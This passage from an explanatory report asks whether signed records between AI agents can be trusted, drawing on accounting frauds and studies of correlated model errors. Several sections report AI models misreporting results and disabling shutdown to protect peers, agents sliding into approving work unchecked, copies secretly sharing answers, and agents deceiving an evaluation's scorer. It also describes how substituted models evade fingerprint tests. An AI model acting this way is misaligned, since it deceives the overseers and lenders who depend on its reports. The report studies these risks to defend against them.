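| Supplier | Receivables (money that customers owe it): $40,000 | Revenue: $40,000 |
| Buyer | Data services expense: $40,000 | Payables (money that it owes suppliers): $40,000 |

If the supplier's clerk mistakenly credits revenue with $4,000 instead of $40,000, total debits exceed total credits by $36,000, so the clerk knows there is an error. If the clerk enters $4,000 as both the debit and the credit, the supplier's books still balance, but its receivable no longer matches the buyer's payable. Comparing the receivable with the payable also exposes a supplier that secretly raises the invoice to $60,000 in its own books.

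A fictitious sale passes all of these tests. The supplier records a $40,000 debit and an equal credit for work that nobody did, a colluding buyer does the same, and all four entries match.

When the sixty days are up, a real customer pays, and the supplier debits cash and credits the receivable. If the sale was false and no money comes, the receivable stays on the books, increasingly overdue, until an auditor asks about it. The auditor may then send the customer a confirmation request, a letter asking it to state in writing how much it owes. The customer's signature on the reply serves the same purpose as the buyer's agent's signature on a joint record.

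### Suppliers' letters at U.S. Foodservice

U.S. Foodservice, an American food wholesaler that the Dutch supermarket group Ahold bought in 2000, earned much of its profit from promotional allowances, which are rebates that suppliers paid if it bought enough of their products. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued four of the wholesaler's executives, whose bonuses depended partly on earnings targets. In *Michael Resnick, Mark P. Kaiser, Timothy J. Lee, and William Carter*, the SEC alleged that they covered any shortfall by recording rebates that no supplier owed. The overstatement came to at least $700 million for 2001 and 2002.

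The auditor, Deloitte, asked the suppliers to confirm the rebates, and many of them signed false letters. The SEC's *Complaint* against four suppliers' representatives alleges that the owner of a poultry company signed and returned a letter listing an opening balance of $1,650,000, payments of $2,315,725, new rebates of $3,850,000 and a remaining debt of $3,184,275. The arithmetic is correct. The SEC also alleges that, on the same day, the owner obtained a side letter in which a U.S. Foodservice vice-president put the true debt at $68,075.97 and promised never to ask for the rest.

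The supplier held a written promise that it would not have to pay, so signing did not go against its own interest. Other suppliers got only a spoken assurance, or were told that the figure was "just an internal number". One sales representative allegedly signed two letters, for a total of almost $34 million, that counted the same rebates twice.

The executives also had to explain why the suppliers weren't paying the rebates. The SEC alleges that at the end of the year they reduced what U.S. Foodservice owed its suppliers for food and credited the same amounts against the rebates, as if the suppliers had settled them. They reversed a large part of these entries early in the next year, and the books balanced throughout.

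Deloitte asked enough suppliers. Judge Wilkinson (2009) recounts in *Public Employees' Retirement Ass'n v. Deloitte & Touche LLP* that the letters let it test between 65% and 73% of the rebates outstanding in its audits for 2000 and 2001. A separate Deloitte team, hired to do internal audits, asked managers for documents that included the suppliers' contracts, which could have shown what the suppliers actually owed. The managers withheld a number of the documents, and the team's supervisor had the team soften its report on the refusal.

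The confirmation process also exposed the fraud. In February 2003, during the next annual audit, Deloitte used it to find that some suppliers owed less than the books showed. Investigators then found further discrepancies and contracts that managers had hidden, as Ahold's *Annual Report 2002* (2003) describes. A fraud of this kind needs false answers from many people every year. If each of 30 suppliers independently had a 90% chance of signing a false confirmation, the chance that all 30 would sign would be only about 4%. Seventeen people connected with suppliers pleaded guilty, and the SEC eventually sued 30 over the letters.

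Ahold also misused joint records in the strict sense, meaning single documents signed by both parties. It owned half or slightly less of five supermarket ventures but counted all of their sales as its own, which the rules allowed only if it controlled them. When its auditors asked for proof of control, Ahold drafted letters saying its view would prevail in any deadlock, and its partners in four of the ventures countersigned them. Side letters contradicted all four. The auditors learned of one side letter in October 2002, and Ahold revealed the other three in February 2003. Its later restatements, which covered both frauds, removed $24.8 billion of revenue.

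A transparency log would not have helped the auditors, because nobody had altered the countersigned letters and the partners would not have entered the side letters in it.

### Trades that cancelled each other out

Two companies can record false sales to each other without leaving an unpaid debt if the amounts are equal and cancel out. In July 2000, the trading division of CMS Energy, a Michigan power company, bought 10 million megawatt hours of electricity from another company and sold the same quantity back at the same price. Neither side intended to deliver any power, and neither made a profit. CMS recorded $380 million in revenue and $380 million in expenses. In *CMS Energy Corp. and Terry Woolley* (2004), the SEC found that such round trips inflated CMS's revenue by $5.2 billion over about a year. CMS settled without admitting or denying the findings.

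The managers wanted their company to rank among the industry's twenty largest traders, which they thought would bring in customers. Two agents that exchange $10 jobs to build up a trading history have the same aim. The individual records could all be accurate, because both companies had agreed on the volume and the price. The deception was visible only to someone who compared each purchase with the matching sale. To make the trades harder to match, a CMS trader began splitting them into smaller parts with slightly different prices and places of delivery.

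The auditor found the first round trip within months but took it for a one-off. In early 2001 it learned of another $1.2 billion of these trades and left the figures unchanged while it researched the rules. When it asked about the second quarter, the division's controller said he believed there had been one trade of $50 million, when the total was about $2 billion. That October the auditor told CMS to count a trade as revenue only if both parties bore real risk, ownership of the power changed hands and each side paid the full price. In March 2002 it made CMS remove $4.2 billion of revenue from its 2001 accounts. CMS did not explain the trades publicly until two months later, after the SEC and the press had started asking questions.

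In August 2001, a trade publication had already reported that one company, Reliant, accounted for about 90% of the CMS division's power sales. CMS responded by finding a second trading partner. The SEC's *In the Matter of Dynegy Inc* (2002) describes two trades that match the new partner's in date and size, and says that Dynegy had to override its own system's volume limits to make them. Reliant later cut its reported revenue by $3.8 billion to remove its round-trip trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Settles SEC Trading Probe*.

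A smaller case is much closer to the cleaning job. In late 2019 Kubient, an advertising technology company in New York, agreed to scan the data of two related customers for signs of fraud, for $1.3 million. The customers agreed to sell Kubient data for about the same amount. Neither side did what it had promised, but each paid the other, according to *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Kubient's auditor received a contract, invoices and reports on the scans. The chief executive had ordered employees to fake the reports.

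In December 2020 an employee who had helped develop the scanning software found other companies' data in the folders that supposedly held the customers' data. The chief executive then wrote to the customers that the data might not have been theirs and offered to repeat the test for free. In the reply quoted in the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), the customers said they had received "a ton of value" and declined the offer, which gave the chief executive a dated, written acceptance of work that nobody had done.

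If a lender had asked the customers' bank whether the customers had paid Kubient, the bank would truthfully have said yes. The lender would also have had to ask whether Kubient had paid the customers.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, accounted for €1.9 billion in missing money by claiming that a trustee held it in Asian bank accounts. For several years the trustee was Citadelle, an accounting firm in Singapore. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted and Sentenced for Falsification of Accounts* (2026), one of Citadelle's directors issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018 that falsely confirmed more than €1.1 billion. The letters went to Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors.

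The auditor, EY, came close to uncovering the fraud in 2016. When EY asked why the trustee's first answer did not match Wirecard's books, Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the answer covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. A second letter arrived the same day, confirming the €150 million Wirecard had reported. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) also reports that a former Wirecard manager told a Munich court about making fake bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name in later years.

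Singapore's OCBC Bank, where the money was supposed to be, could have settled the matter. Fortune (2020) reported that the bank later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there. By then Wirecard claimed to have moved the money to the Philippines. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks it had named denied any relationship with it, according to another report in Fortune (2020). Within days, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist.

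Digital signatures could have exposed any documents that Wirecard's staff forged in Citadelle's name, but not the 13 letters that Citadelle's own director issued.

### Losses when several people take part

Two or more people took part in 49% of the 2,402 fraud cases in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people and $324,000 with three or more.

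The median loss was larger when the accomplices were customers ($372,000) or suppliers ($240,000) than when they were other employees ($200,000). ACFE suggests that groups can get past controls that would stop one person. Larger thefts may also need more people. The figures cover only discovered frauds that people committed against their own employers, so the lender cannot use them to estimate its own risk. Still, it should probably expect a fraud with a willing customer to be among the more expensive ones.

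### Group accounts and related parties

Accountants treat common ownership more strictly than collusion. Suppose one parent company owns both the buyer and the supplier. When it prepares accounts for the whole group, it must remove the $40,000 sale, the matching expense, the receivable and the payable, because moving work between its own companies earns the group nothing from outsiders. The rule applies even if the supplier did the job perfectly and the price was fair. A reputation service for agents could copy this rule by giving no credit for jobs between agents with the same owner.

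The supplier's own accounts will still show the sale, and these may be the accounts the lender sees. Rules on related parties partly close this gap by requiring a company to disclose significant dealings with its parent, sister companies, senior managers and their close relatives, among others. The company may claim that these dealings were on normal market terms only if it can back this up.

These rules depend on someone disclosing who owns each company, and an owner who sets up a second company for a fraud will try to hide the link. The rules also do not cover collusion between unrelated companies. Under the international standard, a customer or supplier is not a related party merely because it does a lot of business with the company. The poultry company would therefore have counted as independent of U.S. Foodservice, and Reliant as independent of CMS.

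### The American rules on confirmation letters

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, adopted a new standard on confirmations, AS 2310, in September 2023 to replace its old one. The SEC approved it that December, and it applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

Under the auditing standard in the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register, the auditor should choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the answers. This makes it harder for a company to steer a request to a friendly employee or write the reply itself. The standard still requires auditors to confirm what customers owe, and it adds a requirement for cash that third parties hold, as CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reports. The auditor is expected to confirm this cash or get reliable evidence by looking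 directly at the records of a knowledgeable outside source.

The new standard would not have governed Wirecard's audit in Germany, but its rule on cash fits that case well, because an auditor who looked at OCBC's own records would have found no account. The rule on sending and receiving letters would have helped less at U.S. Foodservice, where suppliers sent their answers straight to Deloitte but the signers had agreed to lie. A lender that contacts the buyer's agent directly has the same problem, since the agent may also have agreed to lie.

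### Triple-entry accounting

In *Triple Entry Accounting* (2005), Ian Grigg, who designed digital payment systems, proposed replacing separate records with one signed receipt. The payer signs an instruction to pay. The issuer, which runs the payment system, checks the instruction, moves the money and signs a receipt that contains the payer's instruction. The payer, payee and issuer each keep an identical copy. The payer and payee can still keep double-entry books, but they derive the entries from the receipt. Grigg argued that this would make accounts far more reliable, because if one party changed its copy, the others could prove it.

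The proposal would end many disputes about whether somebody paid and make forgery harder. Wirecard would have needed OCBC's key to produce a receipt for €150 million if the bank had been the issuer. But if the auditor had accepted the trustee as the issuer, the director could have signed a false receipt as easily as a false letter.

An issuer's check on payments would not have caught the other cases. The poultry company's letter concerned a debt, so there was no payment to check. Both sides could have signed a shared record of the debt and kept the side letter secret. Kubient and its customers did send each other $1.3 million, and an honest issuer would have signed both receipts, because it would have known that the money moved but not whether anybody had scanned the data.

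The joint records that AI agents sign are weaker than Grigg's receipts in one way, because they carry only the buyer's and supplier's signatures. In Grigg's design, the issuer that moved the money signs the receipt, and that issuer may be independent of both parties.

### When the signers are software

The side letters and round trips would work just as well between AI agents. Their owners can cancel a signed debt in a private message, and the agents can repeatedly sell each other the same service.

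Finding an accomplice is much easier when the signers are software agents. The staff of U.S. Foodservice had to persuade people at one supplier after another, and anyone they approached could refuse or talk. An owner who runs both agents doesn't need to persuade anyone. Even an honest buyer's agent could be a target, since a supplier's agent could send the "internal number" excuse to thousands of agents with almost no effort and keep the signatures of those that accepted it.

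The people who signed for these companies also risked their own money and freedom. Thomsen (2005), in *Statement regarding Royal Ahold and its U.S. Foodservice Subsidiary*, reports that four of the suppliers' signers agreed to pay $25,000 each. Citadelle's director received ten years in prison for the Wirecard letters, and a man who abetted the offences received six and a half, according to The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) reports that the director's brother, who ran another company, went to prison for four weeks for signing letters to Wirecard without reasonable diligence, and that he may not act as a director for five years.

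A court can't imprison an AI agent for signing a record without checking it. It could hold the agent's owner responsible, but the owner may never have seen the record, or may be a shell company in another country. The lender could rely more on the buyer's signature if a named person or a company with assets had accepted liability for whatever the agent signs.

Software could speed up both fraud and auditing. Suppliers signed letters for Deloitte once a year, while two agents could sign thousands of false records before the first invoice falls due. The typical fraud in ACFE's collection lasted twelve months before it was detected. An auditor with software could request confirmation of every transaction instead of a sample, and could search all of a supplier's trades for matching purchases and sales. That search would have found CMS's first round trip at once, though the split trades would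 have taken more work.

Losing human informants may hurt the lender most. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's collection, almost three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. If one owner invents the cleaning job and runs both agents, there may be no employee, customer or supplier who knows about it.

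## Whether two agents from one developer count as two witnesses

Suppose the lender has confirmed that the buyer and supplier have different owners, but both companies' agents run on the same model from the same developer. The agents might misread the cleaned database in the same way, or tell the same false story without exchanging a message. They might also disagree, because each works from its own company's instructions. The value of the second signature depends on what the two agents share:

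| What the agents share | Risk of common error | Risk of collusion | What the lender can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys or operator | One intruder or faulty program can sign for both | One person can order both signatures | Certificates, company registers and bank records, though an owner can hide behind a second company |
| Developer | Moderate, through similar training | Low on its own | The owners' declarations, and tests of the agents' answers |
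| Base model | High, because copies tend to fail on the same inputs | Moderate, because copies can match without contact | The same declarations and tests |
| Instructions | A flawed checklist misleads both | An order to approve everything works on both | Only what the owners disclose |
| Memory | One false note misleads both | Both can read the same script | Access records from whoever stores the files |
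| Reward | Both may skip a slow check if speed pays | High, because both gain from a false record | Contracts and payments, but not secret side deals |

Lenders already know how to investigate owners and payments. The base model is less familiar to them, and most of the research concerns it.

### Mistakes that related models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but these models agreed 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to that rate. In a second collection, of 349 models, it added almost 7, and sharing a base architecture added another 8.

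In the first collection, accuracy had a larger effect than coming from the same company. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' mistakes about 5 points more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Researchers have since estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

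n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For Kohli's nine models, which came from seven families, the correlation r was 0.39 and the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number of independent votes above 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, reports 2.6 votes for a panel of 21 judges. The correlation there was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

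Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies answering forecasting questions, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, so the extra nine brought no measurable benefit.

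The lender can put these correlations into the earlier formula for common error. Suppose again that each agent signs one in 20 false records, so that one signature has a likelihood ratio of 20, and that nobody colludes:

| Pair of signers | Correlation | Ratio for two signatures | Factor the second signature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 400 | 20 |
| Different families | 0.34 | 54 | 2.7 |
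| Same family | 0.53 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Same model | 0.68 | 29 | 1.4 |

With two copies of one model, the second signature multiplies the odds that the record is true by 1.4 instead of 20. If the pair also colludes on one false record in 100, both signatures together multiply the odds by about 22 instead of 29, compared with 17 for one signature. These figures are only illustrations, because the correlations come from forecasts and product labels, where models are wrong more than one time in 20. Nobody has measured the correlation for agents that check deliveries.

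Using a second agent from a different developer does not reliably make the two agents' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was lowest, at 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. These pairs were poorly matched in ability, so a lender that insisted on one would get a more independent but less accurate second signer.

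*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. The study suggests that all three learned from much of the same internet text and had similar training on human preferences. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. A delivery has already happened when the agents sign, so an agent that opens the delivered file need not share that kind of error.

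Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether mixing model families helps in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But two models from the same family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, and two from different families did so 8.9% of the time. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing the models' families told the researchers little about a particular pair.

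The agents' accuracy can therefore matter more to the lender than whether they come from different families. In the table's example, replacing one of two same-family agents with an agent from another family raises the ratio from 36 to 54. Halving both agents' error rates while keeping them in the same family raises it from 36 to about 74.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that works without knowing the right answers. The lender could ask each agent, in separate conversations, whether the cleaned file has fewer than 500 duplicates and whether it has 500 or more. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the true number is. The test misses a pair that consistently gives the same wrong answer. Depending on the set-up, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

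### Matching answers without contact

People who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the main station. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, and copies of a model may share many of them.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player tried to choose the same option as an unseen partner. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural knowledge helped. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less.

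Copies have a larger advantage on open questions, such as naming any city. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) rewarded players for giving the same answer as an unseen partner. Two copies of a model matched 72% of the time, averaged over 16 models, while two people matched 31% of the time. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect, so copies did not need to know about each other to match.

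This weakens questioning signers separately. In the earlier example, three matching answers would give a likelihood ratio of about 29 if liars matched as often as the people in this experiment, but only 2.3 if they matched as often as the copies. Liars would probably find it harder to invent the same row count than to name the same city, so the lender should ask for details with no obvious answer.

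Copies of a model can also find each other's notes by guessing where they are. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz with random answers, showed each copy half of the answers, and told the copies not to share. The copies could write on a common wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's note only by guessing its exact title. On average over five models, copies that lacked an answer found it on the wiki and used it in 17% of cases when there were two copies, and in 56% when there were 128. Groups that mixed two models shared less than expected because each model favoured different titles.

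The rule against sharing affected the models very differently. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared answers in 55% of cases without the rule, but never broke it when it was in place. Copies of Gemma 3 27B broke it in 73% of cases when 16 of them played. Two agents with different owners might similarly leave each other notes in a place that neither owner watches. But sharing helped the copies with their assigned task, whereas a buyer's agent that signs for a delivery that never arrived works against its own task.

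Copies of a model coordinate less well when they have to act differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was the same model and had them play single rounds of simple games. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the two leading models, reached the best joint result in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result in games that required different actions, because both copies made the same choice. This weakness does not protect the lender, because approving a false record requires both agents to do the same thing.

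### Favouritism towards related models

Counting duplicates leaves little room for bias, but a buyer's agent may also have to judge whether a report is good enough to accept. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own model family. Models from four families compared answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for people's blind ratings of the same answers.

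Familiarity may explain much of this. Each word fragment in a relative's answer was about twice as predictable to the judges as one in an outsider's. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they caution that the adjustment does not prove a cause. A buyer's agent could therefore overrate the supplier's work without any motive to help the supplier.

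Other results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher, on average, than the other judges did. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in the three families it tested. The lender should expect a small bias in some pairs. This bias could decide a borderline acceptance but would not explain a signature for work nobody did.

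Sharing a conversation may be a larger problem than sharing a model family. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often rated an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as their own. The effect was strongest for actions the models had just produced, and it shrank or vanished for actions produced by another model or a person. If a hosting company runs the supplier's cleaning and the buyer's inspection in one continuous conversation, the inspector is reviewing what looks like its own work. Running the inspection in a fresh conversation would remove this problem, even on the same model.

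Models have also misreported results to protect another model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to keep a peer running without being asked, for example by introducing deliberate errors or disabling a shutdown process. They knew of the peer only from reading about past dealings with it, and they protected cooperative peers more. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models inflated the scores of underperforming peers to keep them above the threshold for shutdown.

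That is close to signing a false record, but it happened when a peer with a known history was under threat, and no agent is under threat when an ordinary invoice is signed. The risk to the lender would be greater if the supplier replaced its agent after every failed delivery and the buyer's agent knew this. A long trading history, which a lender would normally find reassuring, could make the buyer's agent more likely to protect the supplier's agent.

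### Copies that work for opposing sides

Two copies of a model may be able to take opposite sides if they have different instructions. In the prediction-market study, some copies had instructions to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest copies. Instructions can therefore outweigh a shared model, but this is weak support for a second signature because the dissenting copies were wrong on purpose. The lender needs a copy that notices the other's honest mistakes, and telling it to be strict does not give it knowledge that both copies lack.

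There is better evidence that opposed goals hinder collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market. Two agents that both aimed for long-term profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10% when one agent aimed for immediate profit instead, and to 7% when one could see less of its rival's past pricing. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one barely lowered it, to 21%.

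The buyer and supplier normally have opposed goals, so a buyer's agent that is instructed to protect the buyer's money and can access the database may be a useful second witness, even if it runs on the same model as the supplier's agent. The lender would want to see those instructions. If the owners have agreed to split the advance, they can give both agents the same goal, and two models from rival developers would then sign as readily as two copies of one model.

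Copies of a model also remain somewhat alike when told to differ. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for giving a different answer from their partner, copies of a model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Copies matched less often when the researchers gave them different personas. A buyer could likewise give its agent a checklist and a tool that the supplier's agent does not use.

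### Checking which model signed

The lender could ask each owner which model its agent uses, or look for the developer on an identity card like the one Zou and colleagues propose. But an honest owner may be mistaken. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and describes some that deliver a different model from the one they advertise. In one substitution it reproduced for testing, a small model, GLM-4-9B, answered in place of GPT-5.

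An auditor who can send questions to the agent's model can detect many such swaps. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the replies with those from the developer's official service. Consistent wrong answers are useful because a substitute is unlikely to give the same ones. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, and in simulations the method caught 95% of services that swapped the model on 15% of requests. Auditors can sometimes identify a model even when nobody has declared which one it is. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested its method on ten anonymous releases whose makers had since become known. The method matched seven exactly and contradicted the known identity in none.

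These tests work less well against a supplier that wants to pass them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) describes a provider that recognises the test questions, sends them to the declared model and uses another model for everything else. *Stemma* (2026), which tests whether one model descends from another, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. Timing is also a problem, because an audit in September identifies only the model that answers in September, and the agent may have signed in July with a different one. Hardware proof made at signing could show which model the agent used then, if it covered the model as well as the program around it.

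It is also difficult for the lender to show that two agents are unrelated. A test can find a link to a particular known model, but failing to find one does not rule out a common ancestor that nobody thought to test. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A lender that relied on the developers' names would have counted the models as two witnesses.

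*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should measure how alike models behave and check that measure against the failures the models share. The lender can do this for the two agents by planting false delivery records, as described earlier, and counting how often both approve one. If two copies of one model jointly approve none of 300 false records, the lender has better evidence against shared errors than if it knew only that the agents came from different developers.

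## Whether agents that check each other come to approve without checking

A test with planted false records shows the lender how two agents behaved that day. Agents that trade for months remember each other, and they may check less as their shared history grows. The buyer's agent in the cleaning job could reject every bad file in its first week and, after two hundred deliveries, sign for files without opening them, even if nobody had changed its model or instructions.

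### A rule that neither agent can follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) produced this kind of drift with a game they describe in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two agents play ten rounds, called episodes, and remember all the earlier ones. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), who use the same game in *PROVE*, explain how an episode runs:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The system keeps a complete log of the tools the agent used.
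2. The agents exchange messages about their work. Each can send about 1,000 characters in total.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule permits acceptance only if the agent has received the other's complete log.
4. The system reveals whether each verdict matched the truth and pays both agents 10 points for each one that did. Each agent then writes a private note that it will see in later episodes.

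The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so they never fit into the messages. The rule allows only a verdict of rejection.

In the first episode, the agents obeyed their instructions and rejected each other's work when the raw log was missing. The work was usually correct, so the system usually told the agent that its rejection was wrong. After hearing this several times, one agent wrote in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted work without the log, and the system told it that it was right. Its partner had learned the same lesson, and from then on the two approved each other's work without the logs.

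Across ten models, both agents accepted without the logs at least once in 93.6% of runs. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues compared, the rate of mutual acceptance varied widely between models, from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Greater ability did not prevent it, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and still colluded in 82% of episodes.

Agents can come to approve without checking by open agreement, or because one of them privately relaxes the rule. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a version of the game with three models and classified how collusion began in 45 pairs. Nine pairs had agreed explicitly. For instance, one Gemini agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Cahyono counted the other 36 as private relaxation, including all 15 pairs that ran on GPT-6 Luna. A monitor that read the agents'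 messages, like the one that helped in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, would have found an agreement in only one pair in five.

### Why accepting blind pays

Luo and colleagues show that the drift follows from the scoring. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. An agent that hasn't seen the log can expect the following number of points from its own verdict:

Accept: 10p

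Reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting without checking earns more points than obeying the rule whenever the other agent's work is correct more than half the time. In the paper's runs with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, that work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting without checking earned 8.7 points on average and obeying the rule earned 1.3. The incentive to stop checking is therefore strongest when the other agent is most reliable.

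An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and that accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. Accepting blind is still the better choice if:

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p

This simplifies to:

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

If the partner is right 87% of the time (p = 0.87), the extra penalty has to exceed about 11 points, on a scale where the penalty for an ordinary mistake is one point. At 95% it has to exceed 36 points, and at 99% it has to exceed 196. The fine needed for a false invoice grew in a similar way as audits became rarer. A marketplace would also have to know p to set the penalty, and p differs between suppliers and changes over time.

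The agents' notes show how they respond to this incentive. In the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without a log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. Claude Opus 4.6 agents accepted 97.2% of the time after such a note and 0% of the time after other notes.

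The agents had instructions to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so they were not allowed to break the policy for a higher reward. But the system marked most verdicts that followed the policy as mistakes, within minutes and with perfect accuracy. A buyer's agent would rarely get feedback that fast or reliable. It might still face similar pressure if its owner counted late approvals as failures, the supplier complained about every delay, and nobody noticed skipped inspections.

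### What an unchecked acceptance is worth

Most of the work these agents accepted was correct, and they could satisfy the rule only by refusing everything. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to such a rule. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that agents stop checking than that they lie.

The lender still learns nothing from their approval. Luo and colleagues report 200 verdicts by the untrained Qwen model in the game without logs. The agents accepted 145 pieces of work, of which 124 (86%) were correct, compared with 174 (87%) of all 200 pieces. They accepted 71% of the correct work and 81% of the faulty work, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. With only 26 faulty pieces, this is indistinguishable from 1, the ratio for a reviewer that accepts everything.

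Approval without checking is easy to miss when most of the approvals are accurate. If a supplier completes 99 jobs in 100 and the buyer's agent signs for all of them, 99% of the signed records are true, but only because the supplier is reliable. If the supplier stopped cleaning databases, the buyer's agent would keep signing, and the lender would see no change in the records until buyers refused to pay.

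Agents that have come to approve work without checking it may admit this when asked. In an exploratory test with GPT-6 Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each colluding agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no." All 60 answers were truthful, although the same agents had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work in those episodes. When a partner said its answer might be wrong and asked them to accept it anyway, they accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

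The lender could therefore ask the buyer's agent whether it opened the file. But Cahyono tested this on only one model, and an agent whose owner wants the advance could have instructions to say yes. Agents have also deliberately worked together against a check. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated to deceive an evaluation's automatic scorer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

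### When the reward stops

If agents approve without checking because they are rewarded for it, removing the reward should make them stop. Cahyono tested this by letting pairs play until both agents had accepted without a log in two episodes, then saving their histories. Cahyono then ran several continuations from each history that differed in one respect. Each of three models had 15 histories, all from a version of the game with only two rounds of messages and only code-checking tasks.

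The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without a log:

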